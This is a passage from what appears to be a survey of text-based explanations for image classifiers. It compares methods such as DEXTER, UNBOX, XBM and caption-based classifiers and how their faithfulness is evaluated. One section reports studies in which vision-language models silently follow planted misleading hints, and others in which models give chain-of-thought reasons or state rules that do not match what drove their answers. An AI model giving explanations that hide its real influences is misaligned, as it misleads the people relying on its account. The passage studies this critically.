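FaithTrace was bound to win this comparison because it picks the phrase with the highest influence from the same list. The 3.6% are photographs for which none of the 130 phrases would have raised the score. Comparing the other two methods is more informative, since neither optimises this measure. TEXTER beat Text-To-Concept for four of the five classifiers, which is some evidence that isolating the important features helps. For the fifth, a transformer trained without labels, TEXTER's average was negative.

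Randomly chosen phrases have a negative influence in 85.5% of cases, which is odd because the language models wrote most of the phrases specifically for the predicted class. The cushion example suggests that this happens because the feature vector of a correctly classified photograph already leans towards the class weights, so turning it towards almost any phrase may lower the score. A negative value therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a phrase counts against the class.

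Yamauchi and colleagues also moved the feature vector by larger steps, from 1% to 32% of its length, both towards and away from the phrase. They measured the classifier's confidence from the gap between the class score and the highest rival score, so this test, unlike the ranking of the phrases, accounts for the competing class. With three phrases per photograph, the six steps towards the phrases raised the ResNet-50's confidence by a total of 0.032 for FaithTrace and 0.010 for TEXTER, on a scale from 0 to 1. FaithTrace also scored higher on the other four classifiers. But the test is not an independent check, because it moves the vector along the same directions that FaithTrace used to choose its phrases. None of the measurements involved changing the photographs.

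### Influence without presence

FaithTrace avoids the cushion but can make the opposite mistake of naming a feature that the picture lacks. Suppose the classifier detects a cushion but no whiskers in a picture, giving the feature vector (3, 0). The direction for "whiskers" is now (0, 1), and its influence on the cat score is 1, slightly more than when the whiskers were there. The formula measures how more whiskers would change the score, not how much the existing whiskers contributed. Since 100 of the 130 phrases come from the class name alone, the list can easily contain features that are typical of the class but missing from the picture.

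In one of the paper's examples, a classifier labelled a jay as a little blue heron. Text-To-Concept and TEXTER returned general phrases about birds, such as "bird in motion", whereas FaithTrace returned "wetland habitat". Most training photographs of little blue herons show wetlands, so Yamauchi and colleagues conclude that the background caused the mistake. The phrase suggests that the classifier associates wetlands with herons, but it might have had a high influence even if the features of this photograph contained hardly any wetland. Pasting the jay onto a different background and running the classifier again would show whether the background caused the mistake.

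The product of feature and weight covers both conditions. It is zero for the cushion, whose weight is zero, and for whiskers that aren't in the image. TEXTER uses this product to choose features, but then has to find words for them by similarity. Applying the product directly to phrases is harder because phrases overlap. "Whiskers", "whisker spots" and "cat's face" would each account for part of the same contribution, and dividing it among them would require a rule.

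FaithTrace, like TEXTER, outputs short phrases. "Wetland habitat" is easier to read than a weight, but it leaves out the jay, the heron and the possibility that the classifier was wrong. The steering loop that Sammani and Deligiannis built could in principle produce whole sentences scored by influence instead of similarity. It would then steer GPT-2 toward any wording that raises the score, however strange, and 512 candidates at every step would offer far more chances for such wording than a list of 130 phrases.

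## Describing what a classifier looks for in a whole class

"Wetland habitat" could be a good description of the heron class even if it had nothing to do with how the classifier labelled that jay. An explanation of a class, which many papers call a global explanation, describes what raises the score for that class in general, whereas an explanation of one decision gives the reasons for a single label. Greybox XAI already contains a global explanation, because its regression uses the same Baroque weights for every façade.

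*GLARE* (Vasu and Mangannavar, 2026) illustrates the difference between explaining one decision and explaining a whole class with two questions: "Why did the classifier label this image a wolf?" and "Does it rely on snow in the background to recognise wolves?" No single photograph can answer the second question, because snow might matter in one picture and in none of the others. Anyone who wants to use the classifier where it rarely snows needs an answer for the whole class, as does an engineer choosing between two classifiers or deciding which training photographs to add.

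Three recent methods try to find what a classifier looks for in a class by starting with words, obtaining pictures that fit them and recording how the classifier responds. *Language Model as Visual Explainer* (Yang and Wang, 2024) presents one called LVX. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) uses no photographs, and *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses neither photographs nor access to the network's internals.

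| | LVX | DEXTER | UNBOX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the classifier | Feature vectors | Weights and gradients | Output probabilities |
| Photographs needed | Labelled training set | None | None |
| Source of the pictures | Bing or Stable Diffusion | Stable Diffusion | FLUX.1 |
| Output | Tree of attributes | Written report | Five words |

### LVX: a tree of attributes

LVX builds a tree for each class and then uses it to explain single photographs:

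1. ChatGPT receives the name of the class and lists its attributes under headings such as "Substance" and "Environment". It then turns the entries into sentences, such as "A seal's nose is small."
2. For each sentence, the program collects 5 to 30 pictures from Bing or Stable Diffusion, and CLIP filters out those that don't match.
3. The classifier turns the pictures into feature vectors, which show where the attribute lies in its feature space.
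4. The program matches every training photograph of the class to the attribute with the closest feature vectors. It deletes the attributes with the fewest matches and asks ChatGPT for finer details of those with the most. It does this five times.
5. For a new photograph, the program finds the nearest attributes in the tree of the predicted class and outputs the branches that lead to them.

A tree can show that the network recognises a class's usual surroundings, but not that it uses them to identify the class. The matching does not use the class weights, so a tree for "cat" could gain branches for cushions even if cushions have no effect on the cat score.

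Yang and Wang measure faithfulness by the average distance between the photographs and the attributes in feature space, where lower is better. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, LVX scored −1.186 and the best competing method scored −0.588. But Yang and Wang note that the refinement in step 4 explicitly minimises this distance.

They also compared the explanations with reference trees that ChatGPT drafted and people checked and extended. On a scale where 100 means identical trees, LVX scored 25.99 for the same network. Picking five attributes at random from the predicted class's tree scored 24.59. Most of the agreement therefore comes from knowing the class, and matching attributes to the particular photograph adds little.

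In a user study, 37 people answered 15 questions each, choosing which of four explanations best fitted an image. They chose LVX's explanation 57.7% of the time and that of the runner-up, a trained text decoder, 22.9% of the time. The study measured how plausible people found the explanations, not how faithfully they described how the classifier works.

The paper includes no test with a known shortcut. In the closest experiment, Yang and Wang trained classifiers further, using the trees as additional labels. A ResNet-50's accuracy on sketches of ImageNet classes rose from 24.1% to 31.4%, which suggests that it relied less on details found only in photographs. However, they compared it with the original network, not with one given the same amount of extra training without the trees.

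### DEXTER: from a prompt to a report

DEXTER searches for words that make an image generator produce pictures of the class, as judged by the classifier. TEXTER also generates pictures, but each of those starts from the important features of one photograph. DEXTER needs no photograph:

1. The program starts with a sentence such as "a picture of a … with … and …", with up to six gaps. The language model BERT fills them, and an adjustable vector in front of the sentence influences its choice of words.
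2. Stable Diffusion draws a picture from the completed sentence.
3. The classifier gives the picture a probability p for the class under study.
4. The program adjusts the vector to reduce −log p − Σ log qᵢ, where qᵢ is BERT's probability for the word that has worked best so far in gap i.
5. After repeating these steps, the program collects 50 pictures that the classifier assigns to the class. GPT-4o mini captions each one, then writes a report from the captions and judges whether the class is biased.

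DEXTER replaces the all-or-nothing choice of words with a smooth approximation called Gumbel-softmax, so the gradient can pass from the classifier through the image generator to the vector. That gradient was too weak by the time it reached the vector, so the formula has a second part that rewards BERT directly for words that worked. The search takes about ten minutes per class.

One DEXTER search for the class "patio" passed through "tree", "window" and "house" before ending at "patio", which is correct but useless because it only repeats the class name. Unlike Label-free CBM and U-F²-CBM, DEXTER doesn't filter out class names. Its results are informative when the search finds words for something other than the object itself.

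Carnemolla and colleagues tested this on 30 classes from SalientImageNet, a dataset that records whether a network's five most important features for a class show the object or something incidental. For "dog sled", none of the five includes a sled. The researchers chose 15 classes with only incidental features and 15 with only features of the object. They generated 100 pictures per class from each prompt and counted how many the classifier assigned to the class:

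| Prompt | Classes with incidental features | Classes with features of the object |
|---|---|---|
| Class name alone | 43.1% | 86.4% |
| ChatGPT's description | 41.2% | 78.5% |
| DEXTER's words | 63.0% | 87.9% |

Nearly all of DEXTER's advantage over the class name comes from classes where the network relies most on the surroundings. This is good evidence that the search finds such surroundings, although the results varied widely between classes.

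### Reports on a planted bias

For a stricter test, Carnemolla and colleagues trained two classifiers to distinguish faces of people aged 20 to 29 from those of people aged 50 to 59. They trained one on balanced photographs and the other on a set with too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older one, so it could use gender as a shortcut for age.

GPT-4o mini's reports on the skewed classifier mention the planted bias, but not prominently. For the younger group, they first describe light and medium brown skin tones and idealised facial features, and only then a slight focus on men. For the older group, they mention a predominance of women, but also lighter skin and youthful looks. The researchers had planted only the gender imbalance. Readers can't tell whether the other findings come from the classifier, from the kind of faces Stable Diffusion usually generates, or from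 text about AI bias in GPT-4o mini's training data.

One hundred crowdworkers rated how well the four reports identified the presence or absence of gender bias, and gave them an average of 4.0 out of 5. But the question told them whether the training data had been biased, so they could check each report against an answer that a real user of DEXTER would not have. The reports also resembled reports written from captions of the training photographs, with an average similarity of 0.90 out of 1. All the reports discuss the same age groups in the same format, so some of this similarity would probably occur whatever the classifier had learned.

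DEXTER can also compare classifiers. GPT-4o mini judged the class "jeep" biased in a ResNet-50 but not in a version trained to be more robust. It judged "baseball player" biased in all four networks tested, and Carnemolla and colleagues suggest that the baseball photographs in ImageNet are the cause.

### UNBOX: searching with probabilities alone

Companies often let customers send images to a classifier without revealing its weights. No gradient is available then, so UNBOX replaces it with written advice from a language model:

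1. FLUX.1, an image generator, draws the current prompt, which at the start is "a picture of a random object".
2. The classifier returns its probability s for the class.
3. The program compares s with a moving average of earlier scores to see whether the prompts are improving, and with a target of 1% to see how far there is to go. It converts both results into short instructions.
4. A language model reads the instructions, the best prompts so far and the last ten attempts, and suggests a change. A second call to the model writes the new prompt, in at most 20 words.
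5. Whenever s reaches 1%, the program splits the prompt into words, draws each one separately and scores the pictures. The five best words form the description.

Suppose the average so far is 0.2% and a new picture scores 0.6%. The score is rising but is still 0.4 points below the target, so the language model is advised to continue in the same direction. The search ends when the classifier assigns ten pictures in a row to the class, or after 1,000 steps. At about 15 seconds per step on two powerful graphics cards, a full search takes just over four hours.

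Carnemolla and colleagues scored the five words by how closely their meaning matched the class name. For a ResNet-50, UNBOX reached 0.64 and DEXTER 0.47, while CLIP-Dissect, which uses both the weights and photographs, reached 0.77. For a vision transformer, UNBOX led with 0.49. This is a strange measure for a method meant to find shortcuts, because a program that returned the class name would get a perfect score. A low score may reveal a real bias in the classifier, as the researchers point out, but it may also mean that the search failed.

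The pictures are more convincing. The ResNet-50 often labelled scenes with water, waves or sea animals as "snorkel", and the transformer labelled scenes of typing as "space bar" whether or not the key was visible. If a picture without a space bar gets that label, the space bar can't be the reason. These examples were selected, but they come close to an intervention test.

Both methods also found known shortcuts in two standard datasets. In Waterbirds, where the shortcut is the background, DEXTER's words for land birds were "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard", and its words for waterbirds were "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor". In CelebA, where few of the blond people are men, its words for "blond" were "woman", "person", "head" and "girl", none of which concerns hair. The researchers then had CLIP sort the training photographs by these words and trained new classifiers to do well on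 every resulting group. Accuracy on the hardest group was:

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.6% | 47.7% |
| With groups from DEXTER's words | 90.5% | 91.3% |
| With groups from UNBOX's words | 88.6% | 90.0% |
| With the true groups | 89.9% | 90.0% |

The words worked about as well as the true groups. However, the retraining required the photographs, and the task was easy because any few words that separate water from land would sort the birds adequately. It also helped somewhat that UNBOX's search began with "a picture of a bird" or "a picture of a celebrity".

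The UNBOX paper lists human validation among its contributions but reports no study with people.

### What the generator can't draw

DEXTER and UNBOX can find a cue only if a prompt can name it and the image generator can draw it. If Stable Diffusion can't draw a serliana, putting the word in a prompt won't raise the façade classifier's Renaissance score, and the feature will be missing from the report. Carnemolla and colleagues describe a real failure of this kind. Many ImageNet photographs of howler monkeys show dense foliage with subtle textures that are hard to put into words, so UNBOX's search went back and forth without settling.

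The generator can also add content that doesn't come from the classifier. To test DEXTER for this, Carnemolla and colleagues started searches from misleading words, such as "lion" for the class "tiger". The final prompts worked as well as before, with 76.8% of the pictures assigned to the right class, compared with 75.4% without the misleading words. The search can therefore recover from a bad start, but the test doesn't rule out a bias in Stable Diffusion, which generated the pictures in both cases.

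In another test, Carnemolla and colleagues took the most important visual cue from each report, added it to the class name and generated new pictures. The share of pictures that the classifier assigned to the class rose from 64.7% to 81.1% on average over the 30 classes. It rose for 20 classes, stayed the same for seven that were already at 100%, and fell for three. The clearest failure was "rifle", where adding "individuals in dark clothing" lowered the share by 17 points. They conclude that the reports describe what the classifier uses and are rarely invented.

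The gain could also come from better pictures of the object. When the prompt was only the class name "puck", the classifier recognised none of the pictures, perhaps because Stable Diffusion drew pucks badly or drew something else. Adding a cue such as "ice rink" could help it draw a proper puck, and the classifier would then recognise more of the pictures even if it ignored the ice. Testing the classifier on a generated rink without a puck, or on a puck from a real photograph pasted onto a different background, would separate the two explanations.

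### Generated pictures and real photographs

A picture that raises a class's score may look unlike anything the classifier will ever receive. UNBOX is especially prone to this problem because it saves prompts whose pictures give the class a probability of only 1%. In a classifier with 1,000 classes, that is ten times an equal share, but the classifier may still assign the picture to another class. DEXTER is safer because it writes its reports only from pictures that receive the right label, though even these pictures can be unlike any photograph.

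Yang and Wang acknowledge that the pictures LVX collects may be biased or differ from the training data, and that a picture meant to illustrate a dog's "long tail" also shows its head and legs. They reply that they never train the classifier on these pictures. This protects the classifier, but the pictures can still distort the explanation because they determine what "long tail" means in the feature space. For chest X-rays, they took the pictures from the training set instead, which avoids unrealistic images but requires access to that data.

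An accurate description of a class may not apply to every member. Carnemolla and colleagues explain that one of the three cues that lowered DEXTER's scores, the one for "bubble", was correct but fitted only some kinds of bubbles. Similarly, water may be the strongest cue for "snorkel", but it can't be what led a classifier to recognise a snorkel on a shop shelf.

GLARE keeps the link to individual decisions by building its answers from explanations of real images. A database records which objects mattered to the classifier in each image, and a language model translates the user's question into a database query. For example, a user could ask what percentage of the "bedroom" explanations include both a bed and a wall, and would receive the figure with some of the images behind it. With a 9-billion-parameter model, Vasu and Mangannavar obtained the correct result for 95.2% of 500 test questions,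 compared with 74.4% for a program that used fixed text patterns. These figures measure only how well the questions were translated, so an answer can still be wrong if the stored explanations misidentify which objects mattered to the classifier.

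## Classifiers that decide from a written description

In a language bottleneck, one model describes the picture in words, and another predicts the class from the description. Most of the other methods instead add text to a classifier that would make the same decisions without it. The structure is the same as in Greybox XAI, y = h(g(x)), except that g writes an ordinary sentence e instead of a list of parts. As in Greybox XAI, h can use only what it receives from g, and readers can ask what-if questions, here by rewriting the sentence and running h again.

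### Training the writer through the classifier

In *Explanation Bottleneck Models*, Yamaguchi and Nishida (2024) jointly train a model that describes the image and a classifier that uses the description. They train on images and class labels, without human-written explanations. Their system, XBM, starts from BLIP, an existing image-captioning model. BLIP's image encoder turns the photograph into features, its text decoder writes a sentence from them, and a new classifier based on BERT predicts the class. In the standard version, this classifier receives the image features as well as the sentence.

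As in DEXTER, Gumbel-softmax lets the gradient pass back through the choice of words. For each photograph, training minimises

−log p(y | e, x) − λ · log p(e₀ | x).

The first part is the task loss, which is small when the classifier gives the correct class y a high probability. In the second part, e₀ is the caption that an unchanged copy of BLIP generates for the photograph, and p(e₀ | x) is the probability that XBM's decoder generates the same caption. Yamaguchi and Nishida call this part explanation distillation and usually set its weight λ to 0.1.

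The task loss pushes the decoder towards details that separate the classes. BLIP's caption for a Hummer in the snow mentions a red jeep, while XBM's mentions a truck with off-road tyres. During training on birds, the text for a California gull began to include its yellow beak.

Without distillation, nothing keeps the text readable, because the classifier can learn to use any string of words. When Yamaguchi and Nishida removed this term, the decoder produced gibberish. On the bird photographs, the average CLIPScore fell from 0.79 to 0.51. Perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text improbable, rose from 167 to 431. The effect on accuracy was less consistent:

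| Model | Aircraft | Birds | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP's image encoder, trained as a black box | 77.86% | 83.48% | 90.08% | 65.21% |
| Label-free CBM | 44.47% | 77.74% | 77.91% | 64.28% |
| Unchanged BLIP captions and image features | 45.23% | 68.03% | 80.53% | 56.04% |
| XBM without distillation | 70.78% | 61.94% | 86.59% | 66.58% |
| XBM | 74.09% | 80.99% | 89.47% | 67.83% |

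XBM is more accurate than Label-free CBM on all four datasets. It also beats the black box on ImageNet and comes within four points of it on the other three. But on the aircraft dataset, the version of XBM that writes gibberish also beats Label-free CBM, by 26 points. XBM's accuracy is therefore poor evidence that its sentences contain the reasons for its decisions.

### How much the sentence decides

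For a photograph of an ATR-42, a propeller airliner, XBM describes a small white and blue airplane on a runway with another plane in the background. Nobody could identify the aircraft type from this description. XBM also ranks the phrases by how much the classifier attends to them, and the plane in the background ranks first. The information that distinguishes an ATR-42 from similar aircraft must come mainly from the image features, unless the wording contains a signal readers wouldn't notice.

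Yamaguchi and Nishida tested the sentence's influence by replacing it with random words. Accuracy on the birds fell from 80.99% to 44.42%, and they conclude that the text is a reliable explanation of the prediction. But guessing among 200 species would give 0.5%, so the image features evidently identify many birds without a meaningful sentence. The random words may also have lowered accuracy simply because the classifier had never received any in training. Giving each photograph a fluent sentence about a different species would be a better test. Human descriptions of the right bird raised accuracy only slightly, to 82.21%.

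When XBM's classifier receives only the sentence, language is a true bottleneck. On ImageNet, XBM with BLIP reaches 18.26% this way, compared with 67.83% when the classifier also receives the features. The bottleneck works when the larger vision–language model LLaVA generates the sentence. Text alone then gives between 71% and 74%, at most two points less than text and features together.

The method may work partly because LLaVA's captions name the object. The captions gave 64.01% even before any training on the task, and neither part of the training objective discourages class names. If a caption contains the class name, LLaVA has already classified the image, and that classification still needs explaining.

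### Disaster photographs

Udo and Koshinaka (2024), in *Reading Is Believing*, leave the captioner unchanged and train only a BERT classifier on its captions. They use 12,724 photographs from social media for training and 3,213 for testing, with seven possible labels: six types of disaster, such as flood and hurricane, and "not disaster".

| Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (image) | 78.38% |
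| ViT-Base (image) | 84.22% |
| InceptionV3 with a recurrent network (text) | 42.38% |
| BLIP (text) | 70.55% |
| BLIP-2 (text) | 78.11% |
| CLIP Interrogator (text) | 85.09% |

One photograph from a hurricane shows a rough sea. The oldest captioner's caption described a snowboard near a wave, and BERT predicted "flood". BLIP's caption mentioned an oil rig on a foggy day but not the waves, which is probably why BERT predicted "not disaster". BLIP-2's caption mentioned a large wave crashing, and BERT correctly predicted "hurricane". ViT-Base also predicted "not disaster", but it gave no caption to help a reader find out why.

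The text that gives the most accurate classification is the least like human language. It comes from CLIP Interrogator, which generates prompts for image generators rather than descriptions for people. The tool starts with a BLIP caption and adds the phrases that CLIP matches to the picture from a list of about 100,000. For the rough sea, it produced a long string of near-synonyms for stormy water, and it often adds irrelevant phrases such as "movie poster". BLIP-2's captions are ordinary sentences, but classifying from them is six percentage points less accurate than using ViT-Base.

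BERT is also opaque, so readers can see the whole caption it received but not which words affected its prediction. If the caption is "a stone church with pointed arches under a grey sky", the prediction "Gothic" could depend on the arches or the sky. Deleting "under a grey sky" and running BERT again would quickly show whether the sky mattered. A regression over the words, like the one Wang and Lin used for reviews of doctors, would show each word's weight directly, but would probably be less accurate.

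### Averaging the text with an image classifier

Udo and Koshinaka also combined ViT-Base with the text classifier by averaging their class probabilities:

y = (1 − w) · y_image + w · y_text

The weighted average was more accurate than ViT-Base alone when it used captions from BLIP-2 or CLIP Interrogator and a well-chosen weight w. The paper does not quantify this gain, but suggests that captioners extract different information from images than classifiers do.

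As in Concept-RuleNet, averaging can separate the explanation from the decision. Suppose the caption mentions high waves and bent palm trees, and w is 0.5:

| | Flood | Hurricane |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Text classifier | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.35 |

The decision is "flood", but the text supports "hurricane". The flood score is 0.9 − 0.5w, so the decision would match the text only if w were above 0.8. Even if the two classifiers agreed, the text wouldn't be the reason for the decision. If the text classifier had given flood 0.6, the average would be 0.75, but the image classifier would have chosen flood from the image alone.

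A program could at least report both results: "The description suggested a hurricane, but the image classifier was confident that this was a flood." The reader would then know that the image classifier determined the answer, without an explanation. XBM's standard version has the same problem, but it is harder to see because its classifier mixes the sentence with the image features and has no single weight like w for a reader to check.

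### Multimodal models that give their own reasons

A multimodal chat model can classify a picture and explain the answer in fluent prose. If it writes its reasoning first (chain of thought), that text becomes part of the input for the answer. But the model can still use the picture when it answers, unlike a classifier with a strict language bottleneck.

Menzat, Süss and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models*, tested whether such explanations mention the objects that influence the answer. They used an image editor to remove one object from each picture, then measured the shift in the answer probabilities as half the sum of the absolute changes. If a model went from 90% Gothic and 10% Baroque to 60% and 40%, the shift would be 0.3. They then calculated the correlation between this shift and whether the explanation mentioned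 the object.

They tested eight open models, including Qwen3.5-9B, on over 5,000 pairs of pictures. The models answered questions about pictures and judged whether a statement follows from a picture. These tasks are not classification in the strict sense, but each had a fixed set of answers. The average correlations were 0.200 and 0.129 when the models reasoned first, and 0.303 and 0.264 when they answered first and explained afterwards. Every model had a higher correlation on both tasks when it answered first.

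This is surprising, because an explanation written after the answer cannot have influenced it. Part of the difference may be noise, since reasoning first seems to make the answers fluctuate for reasons unrelated to the missing object. When the editor reprocessed a picture without removing anything, Qwen3.5-9B's answer probabilities shifted by 0.079 on average if it reasoned first, but only by 0.035 if it answered first. Even the higher correlations are weak, so neither order gives a dependable account of what mattered.

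Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, tested a model with misleading hints. In one picture, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly identified an eight-sided polygon as purple. After the researchers added marks to the image that endorsed "red", it answered "red" without mentioning them. Across 50 pictures that it had answered correctly without hints, it followed the marks 44 times and did not mention them in 40 of those cases. When the researchers also added a written hint for the same wrong answer, it followed the hints 49 times. Its explanations mentioned at least one hint in 43 of these cases but the marks in only eight, so an explanation can mention one influence and still omit another.

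They also ran small exploratory tests on newer commercial models, with both kinds of hint at once:

| Model | Task | Followed the hints | Did so without mentioning them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | Polygon colours | 12 of 34 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Art style and visual similarity | 19 of 22 | 19 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Recoloured objects in photographs | 0 of 48 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Polygon colours | 15 of 36 | 2 |
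| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Art style and visual similarity | 19 of 21 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Recoloured objects in photographs | 2 of 49 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Polygon colours | 20 of 42 | 0 |

The numbers are too small, and the test conditions too varied, to rank the models. But the same model could be almost unaffected by hints on one task and follow nearly all of them on another. Classifying façades is probably closer to the questions about art style and similarity than to the questions about colours.

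Another experiment examined which part of the reasoning affects the answer. Rahimiakbar and colleagues took 50 photographs with misleading hints and made Qwen2.5-VL-7B continue from different texts:

| Text before the answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The model's reasoning with the hints present | 3 of 50 |
| Its reasoning for the same photograph without hints | 30 of 50 |
| Only the answer it had given without hints | 38 of 50 |
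| Its reasoning without hints, minus the answer | 1 of 50 |

The text clearly influenced the result, but mostly by naming an answer. The reasons given with that answer had no measurable effect. The last row is less conclusive than it looks, because the edited text contained mainly general strategy, and a specific description of the object might have helped more.

Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, also found that models can reach correct answers through steps that misdescribe the image. Their program detects such steps and has the model rewrite them. This reduced the share of false descriptions but left accuracy about the same, as one would expect if many of the false steps had not affected the answer.

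### Rules that models state and then break

In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow their own rules for naming colours. They showed models line drawings with between 0% and 100% of the object coloured in, asked what share must be red for the object to count as red, and then asked for its colour. GPT-5-mini broke its own rule in nearly 60% of cases when the object had a typical colour. In one answer, it set the threshold at 50%, described an apple as predominantly white, and called it red.

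The models followed their rules better for plain shapes, which have no typical colour. Nemitz and colleagues conclude that knowledge about an object, such as that apples are red, overrides the stated rule. Misperception can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6 estimated the coloured share accurately when asked. With equally dense drawings, Claude Opus 4.6's rule-following was about 5 percentage points worse for objects in their typical colours than for shapes, compared with 25 to 32 points for the other four models.

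The 173 human participants broke their rules too. Those who stated a rule beforehand set the threshold at 60% on average, but began to name the colour at about 33%. Nemitz and colleagues think this is because people tend to overestimate coloured areas. The research they cite found overestimates of 10% to 20%, which may not account for the whole gap. People behaved the same way with apples and plain shapes, so their errors did not depend on what they knew about the object.

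A bird classifier with the same weakness might recognise robins by their general look, give a red breast as its rule, and still label a bird without one a robin. Its explanation would describe a typical robin, just as the model trained on ImageNetX to write explanations described a typical eagle.

### Accuracy against dedicated classifiers

Chat models also have to classify well enough to replace an image classifier. Lawrence, Chasmai and colleagues (2026), in *RealBirdID*, compared two of them with BioCLIP, a CLIP-style model trained on pictures of living things, using about 32,000 photographs of 3,442 bird species:

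| Model | Correct species | Correct genus |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10.4% | 45.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.7% | 52.8% |
| BioCLIP | 17.0% | 57.0% |

BioCLIP had the advantage of choosing from a fixed list of names, whereas the chat models had to answer an open question. The chat models also date from 2025, and later ones may do better.

In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) show how much such conditions matter. On a sample of 625 ImageNet photographs, GPT-4o scored 99.6% when it chose from four labels and the wrong ones were random, 90.7% when the wrong ones were easy to confuse with the right one, and 74.7% when it chose from all 1,000 classes. Errors in ImageNet's labels also distort comparisons with dedicated classifiers. On a larger set, GPT-4o scored 76.4% and the dedicated classifier EVA-02 scored 90.1%. After people corrected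 the labels, the scores were 82.4% and 90.0%, narrowing the gap from about 14 points to eight. However, the corrected set leaves out most wildlife species because labelling them requires experts.

The gap seems to be larger for fine distinctions between species. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (Rayeed, Ma and colleagues, 2026) covers 18 open models. The general models scored 0.731 for an organism's taxonomic class and 0.269 for its scientific name, compared with 0.874 and 0.544 for the specialist BioCLIP-2. But the photographs come from the collection on which BioCLIP-2 was trained, so its training data may have included many of them. Lawrence and colleagues excluded BioCLIP-2 from their comparison because of a similar overlap. *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?* (2026) also found that models with 2 to 8 billion parameters performed well below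 the much smaller BioCLIP, and that some confidently named species that don't exist.

Lawrence and colleagues included 3,253 photographs from which nobody could identify the species, for example because only a bird's song would distinguish it from its relatives. The right response is to decline and give that reason. When the chat models declined, their reasons were often wrong, and rewording the instructions without changing their meaning could raise the share of refusals from 3% to 23%.

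### What words in the decision path leave unexplained

Leakage is possible even if the classifier receives only text. XBM trains its writer and classifier together, so they could develop a code. The stricter version of WeNLEX has the same risk. For example, "white and blue" could indicate one type of aircraft and "blue and white" another. Distillation would hardly prevent this, because both phrases are ordinary English.

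An unchanged captioner cannot develop such a code, but BERT can still learn patterns in the captioner's wording. If CLIP Interrogator added "youtube video screenshot" mostly to pictures of floods, the phrase would become evidence of a flood. Paraphrasing every description with another model before classification would help detect both problems. If accuracy dropped sharply even though the meaning stayed the same, the classifier had probably relied on the exact wording.

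The text also doesn't explain how the captioner produced it. Suppose a captioner has learned to recognise Gothic churches by grey skies and writes "a church with pointed arches" for all of them, because its training captions often did. A text classifier then predicts "Gothic" from the arches:

| Change | Caption | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | A church with pointed arches | Gothic |
| Delete "pointed" from the caption | A church with arches | Baroque |
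| Paint over the arches in the photograph | A church with pointed arches | Gothic |
| Paint the sky blue in the photograph | A church with round arches | Baroque |

Intervention tests show that the caption is faithful to the text classifier but not to the system as a whole. Deleting a word from the caption changes the decision, but in the photograph only the sky affects it.

XBM can produce a heat map for each phrase, but the map comes from the classifier's attention, not the decoder's. The map for "pointed arches" could highlight the arches even if the decoder had written the phrase because of the sky. Editing the photograph and generating a new caption would reveal the mistake.

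## Whether scores and readers notice a wrong explanation

Most evaluations leave the photograph unedited and compare the explanation with it or with a human sentence, or ask people what they think of the explanation. An explanation that is wrong about the classifier can do well on all three kinds of evaluation, and some wrong explanations can also pass an intervention test.

### Wrong explanations that would pass

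Suppose the façade classifier again labels a church "Gothic" because the sky is grey. An art historian has explained the label with the sentence "This is Gothic because it has pointed arches and a rose window." A simplified word-overlap score, which counts only pairs of neighbouring words, would rate three possible explanations as follows:

| Explanation | True of the photograph | True of the classifier | Word pairs shared with the historian |
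|---|---|---|---|
| This is Gothic because it has round arches and a rose window | No | No | 9 of 11 |
| The arches come to a point, and a big circular window sits over the door | Yes | No | 1 of 14 |
| This is Gothic because the sky is grey | Yes | Yes | 3 of 7 |

The first explanation is wrong about both the building and the classifier, but it scores higher because it differs from the historian's sentence by only one word. The second mentions the same features as the historian, but this adds almost nothing to its score.

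Stock phrases also raise the score. Wojciechowski and colleagues used BLEU to check how much their pipeline's texts change with the picture. After they added 20% noise to a picture, the new text scored 30.9 out of 100 against the old one. Texts about different classes scored 26.0 against each other, only about five points lower, presumably because they share wording such as "The model classified this image as".

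A caption only has to mention the arches to score well on CLIPScore, whatever the classifier used. Similarity in CLIP's space doesn't even guarantee that a phrase describes something visible. Yamauchi and colleagues found that, for a photograph of a bird called a bee-eater, the two methods that choose phrases by this similarity returned phrases such as "distinctive chirping sound", even though the classifier receives only pixels.

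Human raters would also prefer the historian's sentence to the grey sky. Asking them whether the text gives insight into the decision doesn't solve this. Wojciechowski and colleagues asked that question and noted that it measures only whether people feel they understand the model.

The result of a covering test depends on what else is hidden along with the named feature. Suppose the pointed arches are near the top of two tall towers, and a white rectangle over them also hides most of the sky. The first number in the classifier's feature vector might then drop from 0.9 to 0.2. The Gothic score would fall from 2.1 to 0.7 and the Baroque score would rise from 0.2 to 0.9, so the decision would change. The explanation "because it has pointed arches" would pass the test, even though the decision changed only because the sky was hidden.

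Something similar may have happened in the experiment by Wojciechowski and colleagues, where covering what a plain captioner had mentioned changed half of the decisions. When they ran their pipeline again on partly covered pictures, an average of 78% of the neurons in the record were different. This could mean that the readers had covered the right regions, or that the network was reacting to the covering rectangles.

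*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on such tests and reports that the results depend on how the tester alters the features, and that different versions of the test can disagree. A better test of the arches would replace them with round ones, leave the sky unchanged, and compare the effect with that of an equally large change elsewhere.

Correct explanations can fail covering tests too. Yamauchi and colleagues point out that these tests favour features with a clear location and can hardly handle relations between features. To remove "ornament crowded around the door", a tester would have to cover the ornament or the door, which would remove more than the relation.

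### Clinicians with text, maps or both

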